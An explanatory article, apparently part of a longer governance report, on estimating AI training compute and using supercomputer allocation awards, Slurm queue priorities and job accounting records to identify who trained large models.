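# Using compute allocation and queue records to identify who trains large AI models

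## What training compute is and what records it leaves

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Totals for large models run to 25 digits or more, so writers give them as powers of ten, such as 10^25 FLOP. Training on this scale occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Somebody has to grant access to those machines, rent them out or build them, which produces records such as awards of machine time, job logs, invoices, export licences and filings with regulators. Investigators can start from these records to find out who trained a model of a given size, although hardly anyone keeps them for that purpose.

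Governments are interested in training compute because it is one of the few things about a model that anyone can measure before the model exists. It is also a rough guide to what the model will be able to do. However, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) warn in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, that this link has weakened as developers find other ways to improve their systems. The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

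### Counting the operations in a training run

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, computers process text in small fragments called tokens. They use the current parameters to predict each next token, measure the error, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce it. They repeat this over trillions of tokens.

For each token, each parameter takes part in about six operations. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, belong to the prediction itself, the "forward pass". Two more carry the error back through the network, and another two work out how that particular parameter should change. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, in a summary of their estimation method, express this as two operations per connection, multiplied by three to allow for the backward pass. For a standard language model the rule is therefore:

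Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The larger version of Apertus, which two Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released in 2025, is exactly this size. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) counted its training operations component by component in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* and got 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, about 7% above the rule. The rule leaves out smaller items, such as the comparisons between tokens in the same passage. It can be further off for "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each token through only some of their parts. For these models, Erben and colleagues count only the parameters that are active for a given token.

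The rule needs the number of parameters and the number of training tokens, which the developer knows and outsiders often do not. *Estimation*, the research organisation Epoch AI's guide to its database of models, notes that papers often fail to report compute plainly. Another method estimates compute from how many chips ran, for how long, and how fast. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces an example of each method from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). By the rule, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another model, with only 1 billion parameters, used 370,000 hours of Nvidia H100 chip time, which comes to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The smaller model took almost nine times as much compute, so size alone is a poor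 guide to training compute.

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts only the operations needed to train the final version of a system, and Erben and colleagues likewise leave out experiments that the developer abandoned. But the total in an account's usage records includes trial runs and failed runs as well as the final one, which is why Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, treat a customer's total usage as an upper bound on the compute used for any single piece of work.

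### Why a run needs so many machines

Developers train AI models on accelerators, chips built for parallel arithmetic, most commonly graphics processors (GPUs). The H100 GPU has a peak speed of nearly 10^15 operations per second in the commonly used 16-bit number format. No training run reaches the peak, because chips spend part of their time moving data or waiting for each other. Sevilla and colleagues recommend assuming that a language model's training run achieves 30% of peak speed. At that rate, a single H100 would need about 665 years to perform 6.3 × 10^24 operations, and 4,096 of them would need about 59 days.

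The Apertus team trained on up to 4,096 GPUs of the same generation and measured 723 tokens per second on each. At that rate, training on 15 trillion tokens would also take about 59 days. Real runs take longer. Hardware failed every few hours, and the team had to save its progress and restart. Allowing for such overheads, Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimated a realistic time of about 90 days. Memory also limits how few GPUs can be used. In their scaling tests, the 70-billion-parameter model needed at least 32 GPUs to fit in memory.

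The chips also have to work as one machine, constantly exchanging results over very fast links. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that large-scale training therefore required chips in one physical location. A big run appears in the records as a large block of linked hardware that one user controls for a long time.

Apertus used far less compute than the largest models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, took roughly 4 × 10^25 FLOP on a cluster of 16,384 H100s. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34% of peak speed. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train AI models has grown about 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because developers spend more. Larger runs cost more, so fewer organisations could have paid for them.

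### Three ways to get the machines

A developer can apply for time on a shared public machine, rent capacity from a cloud company, or use hardware that it owns or that a partner has built for it. This choice largely determines what records exist and who holds them.

Public supercomputing centres grant time to named projects, usually after applicants describe their work, though the rules for awards and queues vary between centres. The team that trained Apertus, for example, acknowledges a grant from CSCS "under project ID a06" on Alps, a machine with 10,752 GPUs. Project members then submit jobs, which are requests to run a program on a given number of computers for a given time, and scheduling software starts and logs each one. Jobs on the Apertus partition were limited to 48 hours, so the team had each job queue its successor under the same name and user. A 90-day run would need at least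 45 such jobs, and the centre's accounts would therefore show it as a chain of large, near-identical entries rather than a single one. The centre holds these accounts, but much of the surrounding information is open because public bodies commonly publish their awards and academic teams acknowledge their funders in print.

Cloud companies keep records to bill customers, maintain the service and detect fraud. Heim and colleagues examined the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six of them. They found that providers already hold customers' names, billing addresses, card data and IP addresses, as well as the type of hardware requested and the hours used. Providers also monitor the power draw of their clusters and the traffic between machines, and some track the activity of individual chips. By design, they cannot normally inspect a customer's code or data. Customers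 can fake much of their personal information but can hardly alter the hours billed, so the records are much more reliable for measuring how much computing a provider sold than for identifying who bought it. Providers keep these records confidential unless they have a reason or a legal duty to hand them over.

When a developer trains on owned or dedicated hardware, there may be no independent supplier to observe the work. Meta provides most of its computing internally, and when Heim and colleagues wrote, OpenAI had a close partnership with Microsoft, as Anthropic did with Amazon and Google. The developer or its partner holds the usage logs, so outsiders have to track the hardware instead. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that chips are physical goods that can be identified, counted and tracked, and only a few companies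 make the best ones. A large purchase leaves sales records and, for some destinations, an export licence.

Large sites also leave energy records. EU rules require data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing capacity to report their energy performance. The Apertus team assumed 560 watts for each GPU module, so the threshold corresponds to roughly 900 modules, and a European site able to host a run like theirs would be well above it. Because each report covers a whole site, it can show that a cluster exists and how heavily it is used, but not what ran there.

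Developers have their own records. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that providers of general-purpose AI models in the EU must document how they estimated their compute and notify regulators of models above a certain size.

| Route | Record | Typical contents | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public machine | Award of machine time | Project, machine, amount granted | The centre or funder; often public |
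| Public machine | Job accounts | User, project, computers used, start and end | The centre |
| Cloud | Customer file | Names, addresses, payment details, IP addresses | The provider |
| Cloud | Billing record | Type of hardware, quantity, hours | The provider and the customer |
| Public machine or cloud | Telemetry (measurements during a job) | Power draw, network traffic, chip activity | The centre or provider |
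| Own or dedicated hardware | Internal usage logs | Jobs, chips, hours | The developer or its partner |
| Own or dedicated hardware | Sales and export records | Chip type, quantity, buyer | The seller; the licensing government |
| Own or dedicated hardware | Site energy report | Installed power, energy use, data traffic | The operator; the authority that receives it |
| Any | Compute estimate and legal filing | Method, FLOP total, model | The developer; the regulator |
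| Any | Paper or technical report | Whatever the developer chooses to disclose | Public |

Records for larger models are generally less open. Heim and colleagues observe that the most advanced research happens at or in partnership with the largest cloud and technology companies, where nearly everything is private. Public machines are much easier to study, but the work on them is smaller. Apertus was the most significant workload that had run on Alps, one of the ten most powerful machines in the world, but it used only about a fifteenth of the compute of a 10^26 FLOP run.

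### Four questions between a record and a name

None of these records identifies a trainer by itself. An investigator has to settle four separate matters:

1. How much compute did the account use?
2. Did that compute go into training?
3. Who was behind the account?
4. Which model came out?

Knowing that a customer rented ten thousand accelerators for three months is not enough to tell who trained which model. The customer might have trained one large model or several small ones, or might have trained nothing and used the chips to serve a finished model to the public. The account might be in the name of a subsidiary or a front for somebody else. Even a developer known to have trained something may have several models of about the right size.

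Heim and colleagues treat the same four matters as separate technical checks and rate how feasible each was for a cloud provider in 2024. They rated measuring compute as feasible for large workloads. Telling large-scale training from the everyday running of a model was "likely feasible", as was establishing identity if the provider was rigorous. They judged it impossible to verify which model a customer had trained, or on what data, without looking at the customer's code or data.

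Someone with only the job accounts for Apertus could add up the GPU-hours (the team puts its main run at around 6 million), notice the long chain of large jobs, and trace the project number to the people who hold the grant. Linking the jobs to a particular model is harder, because the same team also trained an 8-billion-parameter version on the same machine. The team's technical report establishes the link by giving the model's name, size and compute together. Many commercial developers publish nothing comparable. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes "systemic opacity in key areas" across the industry.

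The sections below first describe how public machines allocate and record their time, then take up the four questions in order. The question of which model was produced leads to reporting laws, because a developer's own filing may be the only document outside the company that lists a model's name with its compute.

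## How shared supercomputers allocate time and what they record

Before a research team can use a public supercomputer, a committee or the centre's staff must grant it an allocation, which is an amount of machine time for a named project over a fixed period. To get one, the team has to explain what it plans to do. Then, each time a member of the team wants to run a program, scheduling software determines when the job can start. The scheduler records which project ran the job, for how long and on how many computers, but almost nothing about the job's purpose.

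### Winning time on US machines

US centres usually grant time in node-hours. A node is one computer in the cluster, and a node-hour is the use of one node for one hour. Each of the 9,856 nodes in Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, has four accelerators, so 1,000 node-hours there equal 4,000 accelerator-hours.

The US Department of Energy (DOE) allocates time on Frontier, and on Aurora at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, mainly through three programmes. The largest is INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment), which allocates up to 60% of the time on each machine. INCITE accepts proposals from researchers at universities, government laboratories and companies, whether or not they are in the US and regardless of who funds them. It expects awards for 2027 to range from 500,000 to 2 million node-hours, which is 2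 to 8 million accelerator-hours on Frontier, and may make larger ones. The main training run for Apertus took about 6 million GPU-hours, so a large INCITE award could in principle cover a project of that size, although the chips differ in speed.

INCITE's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors* requires applicants to describe their research, their methods and how well their software runs on the machine in up to 15 pages. Applicants also fill in a table of milestones, listing the software, node-hours, tasks and dates for each. They set out who will do what and attach short biographies of the lead investigators. A team that wanted to train a large model would therefore have to describe the training, estimate the node-hours it would need and name the people responsible months before the first job ran.

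An international panel of scientists reviews INCITE proposals, giving the most weight to potential impact. Staff at the two computing centres separately assess whether each team is ready to use the machine and whether its request is reasonable. A committee of programme and centre managers then makes the awards. Proposals for 2027 were due on 15 June 2026, and INCITE expects to announce the results in November. For 2023, the committee received 97 proposals, which together asked for more than 102 million node-hours, and awarded time to 56 projects, according to Newswise's *INCITE program awards supercomputing time to 56 projects*.

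Companies can keep their results proprietary if they pay the full cost of the machine time, but they face the same peer review and reporting requirements. Every participating institution must sign a user agreement before its researchers get access. The centre therefore has a contract with each organisation behind a project, as well as a list of individual users.

The second programme is the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), named after DOE's office for Advanced Scientific Computing Research. It favours high-risk projects close to DOE's mission, work on national emergencies, and researchers new to machines of this size. AI projects are eligible (DOE Office of Science, *Proposal Submission Information*). According to insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025), ALCC has 10% to 30% of the time on Frontier, Aurora and two smaller machines.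 DOE Office of Science's *Call for Proposals* set a deadline of 26 January 2026 for the year starting on 1 July, with decisions in late May.

Each centre's director controls most of what remains. At Oak Ridge the director's share was 10% in 2021 (Parete-Koon, 2021). OLCF, the part of the laboratory that runs Frontier, accepts applications for this discretionary time all year, and an internal council and independent referees review them (*New to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility?*). Much of this time goes to teams adapting and testing their software. INCITE applicants need performance measurements from the machine they request, and the programme encourages them to use discretionary time to collect these. An investigator who finds a large award may therefore also find a smaller, earlier one to the same team.

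The recipient named on an award may not be the final user. According to Parete-Koon, ALCC supplied the Oak Ridge time for a COVID-19 research consortium in 2020. The consortium then divided 2.3 million node-hours among 21 of its own projects.

### Faster access in Europe

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), an EU body that buys and runs supercomputers with its member countries, offers companies much quicker access through "AI Factories", centres that combine an AI-ready supercomputer with technical support. Industrial users get up to 30% of EuroHPC's share of the machines' time, according to the ADR Association (2025), a European industry and research body for AI, data and robotics. They must be in an EU member state or a country that takes part in certain EU research programmes. Small and medium-sized AI companies pay nothing, and other companies can buy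 time, according to LUMI's *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories*.

Companies choose between three access modes based on how much computing time they need. EuroHPC JU promises Playground access, for the smallest requests, within two working days (*Playground Access to AI factories*, 2025). Staff check that applicants are eligible and that the work suits the machine, but applicants do not compete on merit. Fast Lane access offers up to 50,000 GPU-hours, with approval within four working days (EuroHPC JU, *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*). Larger requests go through Large Scale access, which has two cut-off dates a month. Technical and scientific reviewers assess each proposal, and successful applicants get access within ten working days of the cut-off, according to Granted's *EuroHPC JU Large Scale Access to AI Factories for Industrial AI Innovation*, a copy of the official call on a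 grant-listing site.

Universities and public bodies use a separate track, AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects. EuroHPC JU puts these proposals through technical and peer review too, and successful teams receive a six-month allocation within a month of the cut-off.

| Route | Who may apply | Size of award | Review | Speed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE | Researchers in any country, including at companies | Usually 500,000–2 million node-hours | International peer review and technical assessment | About 5 months | 1–3 years |
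| ALCC | Universities, industry, government agencies | Small to medium | Competitive review | About 4 months | 1 year, renewable up to 3 |
| Oak Ridge discretionary | Mainly teams preparing or testing software | Small | Internal council and referees | Open all year | Often 6–12 months |
| EuroHPC Playground | New industrial users, small companies | Small | Eligibility and technical check | 2 working days | 1–3 months |
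| EuroHPC Fast Lane | Companies familiar with supercomputers | Up to 50,000 GPU-hours | First come, first served | 4 working days | 1–3 months |
| EuroHPC Large Scale | Companies with high-impact projects | Over 50,000 GPU-hours | Technical and peer review | 10 working days from cut-off | 3, 6 or 12 months |
| EuroHPC AI for Science | Universities, public bodies, companies in EU projects | Varies by machine | Technical and peer review | 1 month from cut-off | 6 months |

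Training Apertus would have taken 120 maximum-size Fast Lane awards. The two quickest modes, which require the least paperwork, are therefore much too small for a model of that kind. Anyone training such a model on these machines would need an award that reviewers had examined.

### How Slurm orders the queue

Once a project has its allocation, its members can submit jobs. Each request gives the project to charge, the number of nodes and a maximum running time. On a busy machine, the job then has to wait. Many centres manage the queue with a program called Slurm. In a common arrangement, Slurm gives every waiting job a priority score:

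Priority = (W1 × fair-share) + (W2 × job size) + (W3 × quality of service) + (W4 × partition) + (W5 × age)

Each factor is a number between 0 and 1, and the centre chooses the weights, W1 to W5. The factors have the following meanings:

- **Fair-share** is higher for projects that have recently used less than their share of the machine.
- **Job size** rises with the number of nodes that the job needs.
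- **Quality of service (QoS)** is a class of service that the user selects, with its own priority, limits or price.
- **Partition** is a named group of nodes, often with the same hardware. A centre can give extra points to jobs that need a particular group.
- **Age** is the time that the job has already waited while eligible to run.

Kestrel, a supercomputer at the US National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), uses this formula. The table below applies the weights from NLR's *Job Priorities on Kestrel* to two invented jobs. The first is a small job from a project that has used little of its share, and the second is a large job from a heavy user. Neither user has asked for high priority or a favoured partition. Weights and points are in millions.

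| Factor | Weight | Share of total | Small job: factor | Small job: points | Large job: factor | Large job: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair-share | 397.7 | 52% | 0.9 | 357.9 | 0.2 | 79.5 |
| Job size | 221.8 | 29% | 0.05 | 11.1 | 0.8 | 177.4 |
| Quality of service | 76.5 | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Partition | 38.2 | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Age | 30.6 | 4% | 0.5 | 15.3 | 0.1 | 3.1 |
| **Total** | **764.7** | **100%** | | **384.3** | | **260.0** |

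The small job has a much higher priority. The owner of the large job could request high priority, at twice the normal charge, and wait 14 days for the age factor to reach its maximum. The large job would then have 364 million points, still fewer than the small job has now. It would do better if its project stopped running other jobs long enough to raise the fair-share factor to 0.52. With nothing else changed, the large job would then overtake the small one.

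To calculate fair-share, Slurm compares the time that a project was entitled to with the time that it has recently used:

Level fair-share = S / U

S is the project's portion of all the time granted to a group of projects, such as those of one government office. U is its portion of the group's recent use. A project granted 20% of the group's time has an S/U ratio of 2 if it accounts for 10% of recent use, and 0.5 if it accounts for 40%. Slurm calculates the same ratio for offices and for the larger bodies above them, then ranks all the projects in a single list. A project's rank determines its fair-share factor. Because Slurm ranks the larger bodies first, a project that has used less than its share can rank below a heavier user from elsewhere if its office is busy.

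Older use counts for less in a project's fair-share factor. On Kestrel, the weight of past use halves every seven days, so after four weeks a job counts for a sixteenth of its original weight. The half-life varies between centres. *How Much Does Submitting a Burst of Jobs Impact Waiting Time?* (Garénaux and Bodin, 2026) reports a half-life of 14 days on Jean Zay, a French national supercomputer. A project that finished a very large run two or three months ago can therefore have almost the same fair-share factor as one that has run nothing all year.

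Jobs do not always start in order of priority. Suppose the first job in the queue needs 2,000 nodes, but only 1,500 will be free for the next three hours. Slurm can run a lower-priority job on the free nodes if it should finish within three hours, because this does not delay the large one. This is called backfill. It depends on the running times that users give when they submit their jobs, and NLR notes that inaccurate estimates make it less efficient. A project can also ask the centre for a reservation, which sets nodes aside for its exclusive use during an agreed period, whatever the priority of other projects' jobs.

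### Argonne and Oak Ridge favour large jobs

On Kestrel, job priority depends most on recent use, while Argonne and Oak Ridge give more weight to job size. Under the *Queue and Scheduling Policy* of the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF), which runs Aurora, larger jobs get higher priority. Priority also depends on which programme awarded the time and whether the project has any of its allocation left, and shorter jobs gain priority faster. At the start of most weeks, Argonne gives large jobs on Aurora a further boost.

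Argonne also lets INCITE and ALCC projects overrun their allocations. In the first 11 months of its allocation year, a project that has used up its time can keep running jobs in the regular queues until it reaches 125% of its award, but only jobs using at least 20% of the machine. Its smaller jobs go into low-priority queues. All its production jobs go into those queues in the last month or once it passes 125%. Argonne does not guarantee the extra time, though projects can apply for more.

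Oak Ridge has a mandate to devote much of Frontier to jobs that need a large part of the machine. According to OLCF's *Frontier User Guide*, priority depends mainly on how long a job has waited, but a job of 5,645 nodes or more counts as if it had already waited eight days, and one of 1,882 to 5,644 nodes as if it had waited four. Smaller jobs get no such credit. Time limits also depend on size. Jobs of 184 nodes or more may run for 12 hours, those of 92 to 183 nodes for 6 hours, and those of 91 nodes or fewer for 2 hours. A separate partition allows jobs of up to 64 nodes to run for up to 24 hours.

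These rules would reverse the order of the two jobs in the Kestrel example. The small job had waited about seven days and the large one about a day and a half. If the large job asked for 80% of Frontier's nodes, it would get eight days' credit, for a total of about nine and a half days, and move ahead of the small job. Its project's heavy use would not lower the job's priority as long as the project stayed within its allocation.

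Once a project has used all its time, Oak Ridge treats its jobs as if they had been submitted 30 days later than they were. Once it has used more than 125% of its time, the penalty rises to 365 days, and the project can run only three jobs at once. Even a job that fills the machine would then wait behind almost everything else, but it could still run if there was room.

Because of the time limits, a 90-day training run on Frontier that needed 184 nodes or more would appear in the records as at least 180 jobs, four times as many as on the Swiss machine that trained Apertus. Users can link such jobs with a Slurm setting that delays each one until earlier jobs with the same name and user have ended.

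### What a job's priority can and cannot reveal

An investigator who can see the separate parts of a priority score can tell how much time the project was entitled to and how much it has used recently, relative to others. They can also tell how large the job is, how long it has waited and whether the user spent extra allocation to start sooner. The total alone is much less informative. On Kestrel, a score of 260 million could belong to a large job from a heavy user or a small job from a project with moderate use.

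The priority score does not depend on what a program does, so a climate simulation and a language model's training run would get the same priority if they needed the same number of nodes and came from projects with the same record of use. Job size is a weak clue to a job's purpose on Frontier and Aurora, because the centres push every project towards large jobs. Oak Ridge encourages users to make their jobs as large as their software allows, and INCITE looks for projects that need about a fifth of a machine. A later section explains other measurements that can help to separate training from simulation.

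Slurm also recalculates a job's priority while the job waits, and centres do not necessarily save it. Garénaux and Bodin had no priority field in the Jean Zay records they studied, so they had to reconstruct each user's past use with the help of Slurm's source code.

A job's waiting time is a poor substitute. Garénaux and Bodin examined about 80,000 jobs from one week in October 2025 and 95,000 from a week in March 2026. Many users submitted long series of identical jobs within a few minutes. For more than 40% of all jobs, the correlation between waiting time and the job's position in its series was above 0.8. Fair-share could not explain this, because the delay disappeared between one series and the next, while the user's past use would still have counted against them. The researchers suspect that a separate mechanism slows bulk submissions. Two identical jobs can therefore have very different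 waiting times because of what else their owner submitted that day.

### What an accounting record contains

When a job ends, Slurm keeps an accounting record. The table lists the fields Garénaux and Bodin received from Jean Zay, which are typical of such records.

| Field | Content | Use to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Job ID | A number for each job | Separates one job from another |
| Account | The project charged | Links the job to an award |
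| User | The person who submitted it | Links jobs by the same person |
| State | How the job ended, such as "completed" or "cancelled" | Helps to trace interruptions and restarts |
| Submission, start and end times | Dates and times | Shows waiting time and puts jobs in order |
| Elapsed time | Seconds of running time | Gives the duration of use |
| CPUs and GPUs | Numbers assigned to the job | Gives the amount of hardware |
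| Partition | The group of nodes used | Often identifies the type of chip |
| Quality of service | The class of service chosen | Shows the limits that applied |

The account field is often the most useful for identifying who ran a job, because it links the job to a proposal, a named investigator and a purpose. The partition is important for working out how much computing the job did. On Jean Zay, one partition has only nodes with four H100 GPUs and another has only nodes with older V100s, so the partition name identifies the chip.

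Records at other centres can include more. On Frontier, users can ask for a job's name and the list of nodes it ran on. The name may hint at the job's purpose, but users can choose any name they like. OLCF also tells users never to put sensitive information in job names, which gives anyone who wants to hide a job's purpose an official reason to choose an uninformative name.

Several fields are easy to misread. On Frontier, Slurm counts each accelerator as two GPUs because it contains two processors with separate memory. Someone who read the GPU field as a count of whole accelerators would get twice the true number. On Jean Zay, the "CPU" field shows twice the number of physical processor cores. Slurm can also round up a request there to a whole node or a fixed part of one, so a job may hold more hardware than its owner requested.

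Filtering jobs by the state field is risky. *SAKURAONE* (2026) describes a cluster that a single organisation used to develop language models. Cancelled jobs took up 73.5% of the GPU time used, so an investigator who excluded them as failures would have missed nearly three-quarters of the use. Garénaux and Bodin excluded jobs that Slurm had requeued or that had stopped when a node failed, to avoid duplicate job numbers. This made sense for a study of waiting times, but it could be a serious mistake when adding up the compute used in a training run, because long runs on thousands of chips suffer many such failures.

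### Charges are not the same as use

Centres turn these records into charges against each project's allocation. Oak Ridge uses a simple formula:

Node-hours = nodes requested × (end time − start time)

A job that runs on six nodes for an hour counts as six node-hours, even if the program uses only two processor cores on each node. A job that crashes because of a mistake in the user's program still counts. But if a system failure prevents Slurm from writing an end record, Oak Ridge leaves the job out of its usage figures, even though the nodes may have run for hours.

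Charges can also be higher or lower than the time a project used. Kestrel charges double for high-priority jobs, so a 60-hour job is charged as 120 hours, and anyone who treated the charge as running time would overestimate the computing by a factor of two. Projects are charged for reserved time even if they don't use it. At Oak Ridge, the charge for reserving 2,000 nodes for eight hours is 16,000 node-hours, even if some of the nodes stand idle, though the centre cancels a reservation if use stays below half for more than 30 minutes. Kestrel has a "standby" class for jobs that run only on idle nodes, and these jobs do not reduce the project's balance. This class is the default for projects that have used their whole allocation.

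An award is therefore a poor guide to how much computing a project did. A project may use only part of its award, or well over 100% of it under Argonne's or Oak Ridge's rules. Individual job records are better evidence than the award or the remaining balance.

### Who can see the records, and for how long

On Frontier, members of a project can see how much computing time it has used, broken down by month, member and job size. Any user can list the jobs in the queue, including the names their owners gave them. The centre's staff can see the full accounting records. People outside see only what the centre, the funder or the project chooses to publish.

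Slurm lets each centre set how long to keep job records, so there is no standard period. The computing centre of IN2P3, France's national institute for nuclear and particle physics, assembled a complete set of job records for 2024, including some jobs that ended in 2025, so it must have kept or copied the oldest records for about a year. A job's output files may disappear much sooner. Oak Ridge deletes files older than 90 days from Frontier's main working storage, so the accounting record may outlast any copy of the model at the centre unless the team archives the model.

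Award announcements are the most useful public source. INCITE's usually give the investigator, institution, machine, node-hours and a brief statement of purpose. For example, INCITE gave Silvia Crivelli, a researcher at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 200,000 node-hours on Frontier to build clinical language models for public health surveillance, according to the Crivelli Group's *Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment (INCITE) Program*. The announcement links a person to a type of model and an amount of machine time, but it predates the work and does not name the finished model. Later documents may supply the missing details, since INCITE requires users to report regularly and to acknowledge the programme in their publications. EuroHPC JU likewise expects users of its AI Factories to acknowledge the machine and to submit a report when the allocation ends.

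Centres publish individual job records much less often. The *IN2P3 Computing Center 2024 Workload Dataset* (2026) is an exception. It is public and has one line for every job, with the sensitive fields disguised. But only one of that centre's partitions runs jobs across more than one machine, so the centre is unlikely to host a large training run.

The Jean Zay records, which cover more than a thousand H100s, are not public. IDRIS, the centre that runs the machine, replaced the names of users and projects with codes before giving the records to Garénaux and Bodin. The two researchers explain that publishing the records would still be unsafe, because some users have such distinctive habits that others could recognise them. A months-long chain of near-identical jobs on hundreds of GPUs would be more distinctive than most users' habits.

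## Converting usage records into training compute

A job's accounting record gives the number of accelerators and how long the job held them. To convert this into training compute, an analyst also needs the accelerators' peak speed and the share of it that the program achieved. The European Commission's *Training compute of general-purpose AI models* (2025), an annex to its guidelines for AI developers, gives the formula:

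C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of accelerators, and L is the time in seconds. H is the peak speed of one accelerator in FLOP per second, and U is the average utilisation, the share of that peak that the run achieved.

If the records are in node-hours, the analyst first converts them to accelerator-seconds by multiplying by the number of accelerators in a node and by 3,600. One node-hour on Frontier is 14,400 accelerator-seconds. Good records of a job give N and L almost exactly. H comes from the manufacturer's specifications, but outsiders usually have to guess U.

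### Choosing the right peak speed

An accelerator has several peak speeds because it works faster on shorter numbers. NVIDIA lists the main server version of the H100, called SXM, at 1,979 trillion operations per second in 16-bit formats and 3,958 trillion in the 8-bit format FP8. According to a footnote in NVIDIA's data sheet, both figures assume "sparsity", and the speeds are half as high without it. Sparsity sets half of the parameters in each small group to zero so that the chip can skip them. Ordinary training does not use it, so the right 16-bit figure is about 989 trillion. Using the listed 16-bit figure would double the compute estimate, and using the FP8 figure for a 16-bit run would quadruple it.

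The name "H100" also covers the PCIe version, a slower card with a 16-bit peak of about 757 trillion operations per second without sparsity. If a record gives only the name, using the SXM version's peak could give a figure that is 31% too high.

Supercomputer centres tend to advertise speeds in the 64-bit format that scientific simulations need. OLCF gives Frontier's 64-bit peak as about 2 × 10^18 operations per second. AMD lists a 16-bit peak of 383 trillion operations per second for the MI250X, the accelerator in Frontier. Frontier has 39,424 of them, so its 16-bit peak is about 1.5 × 10^19 operations per second, roughly seven and a half times the advertised figure. Slurm counts each MI250X as two GPUs, and AMD's figure covers both together.

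### Theoretical and empirical estimates

Heim and colleagues describe two ways for a provider to estimate a customer's compute. For one of them, a theoretical estimate, the provider adds up the peak speeds of the accelerators it assigned, then multiplies the total by the time the customer had them and by an assumed utilisation. Billing data or job records are enough for this. Cloud companies bill on-demand machines in units from seconds to hours and reserved machines in units from days to months. A long reservation may include a lot of idle time.

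An empirical estimate uses measurements from the running hardware instead of an assumed utilisation. Accelerators have counters that record how many instructions they have executed. Providers can also measure how much data moves in and out of a chip's memory and between chips. If they cannot read the counters, they can use power draw. A working node draws much more power than an idle one, but power does not rise in proportion to speed, so providers must calibrate the measurement for each type of chip.

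Measured figures can also mislead, because many monitoring tools report "GPU utilisation" as the share of time the chip was doing anything at all. A training run can score nearly 100% on that measure while achieving a third of peak speed, so an analyst who put the 100% into the formula would overestimate the compute about threefold. According to Erben and colleagues, current tools cannot separate the utilisation of programs that share a GPU. If those programs use different number formats, the researchers recommend using the peak speed for the shortest format, although this may overestimate the total.

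Counters also include work that the legal definition leaves out. To save memory, some training runs throw away intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. The European Commission lets developers exclude this repeated work. Repeating the whole forward pass adds two operations to the usual six for each parameter and token, so even an accurate counter could give a total a third higher than the reportable one.

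### Adding up the jobs in one run

Time limits split a long training run into many jobs, and hardware failures split it further. Erben and colleagues put the failure rate of a 100,000-GPU cluster at about one every 30 minutes.

Developers save the model's state at regular intervals so that when a job stops, the next one can continue from the latest save. The new job has to repeat any work done since then, so if the team saves every hour, a failure wastes half an hour of computing on average, plus the time needed to restart. The usage records include this wasted time, even though it adds nothing to the finished model.

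An analyst can reassemble a run in five steps:

1. Collect all the jobs charged to one project, including those that failed or that somebody cancelled.
2. Separate them by partition, so that each group used one type of accelerator.
3. Within each group, pick out the large jobs of the same or similar size, and check whether they share a user or a job name.
4. Put these jobs in order of date and look for a chain in which each job starts soon after the previous one ends.
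5. Multiply accelerators by running time for each job, add up the results, and apply the peak speed and utilisation.

The following invented example shows part of a run on H100s at a centre with a 48-hour limit.

| Job | GPUs | Hours | Final state | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,048 | 48 | Reached time limit | 98,304 |
| 2 | 2,048 | 31 | Node failure | 63,488 |
| 3 | 64 | 6 | Completed | 384 |
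| 4 | 2,048 | 48 | Reached time limit | 98,304 |
| 5 | 4,096 | 20 | Cancelled | 81,920 |

Jobs 1, 2, 4 and 5 look like one run that doubled in size near the end. Together they used 342,016 GPU-hours, or about 4.9 × 10^23 FLOP at 40% utilisation. Job 3 is probably a test of a saved model. It is the only job marked "completed", which is why step 1 includes jobs without that status. An analyst who kept only jobs with exactly 2,048 GPUs would miss about a quarter of the run.

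If a run moves to a different type of accelerator, the analyst should calculate the compute for each period separately and add the results. The European Commission also allows a single calculation with an average peak speed, weighted by the number of accelerators of each type, but that average is accurate only if all the types ran for the same length of time at the same utilisation.

### Why an account's total is an upper bound

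Usage records cannot always show whether a chain of jobs was one run. Twenty jobs of the same size could be one model restarted 19 times or 20 smaller models trained one after another. The account's total compute still gives an upper limit for any single run. If an account used 3 × 10^24 FLOP altogether, no run on it can have used more. Heim and colleagues point out that this limit works even when the provider knows nothing about what the customer was doing.

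The upper limit is reliable only if the analyst assumes a high enough utilisation. If the analyst assumes 30% and the run achieved 45%, the calculated "maximum" will be a third less than the compute the run used. For a safe limit, the analyst should use the highest plausible utilisation and the peak speed of the fastest number format the run could have used.

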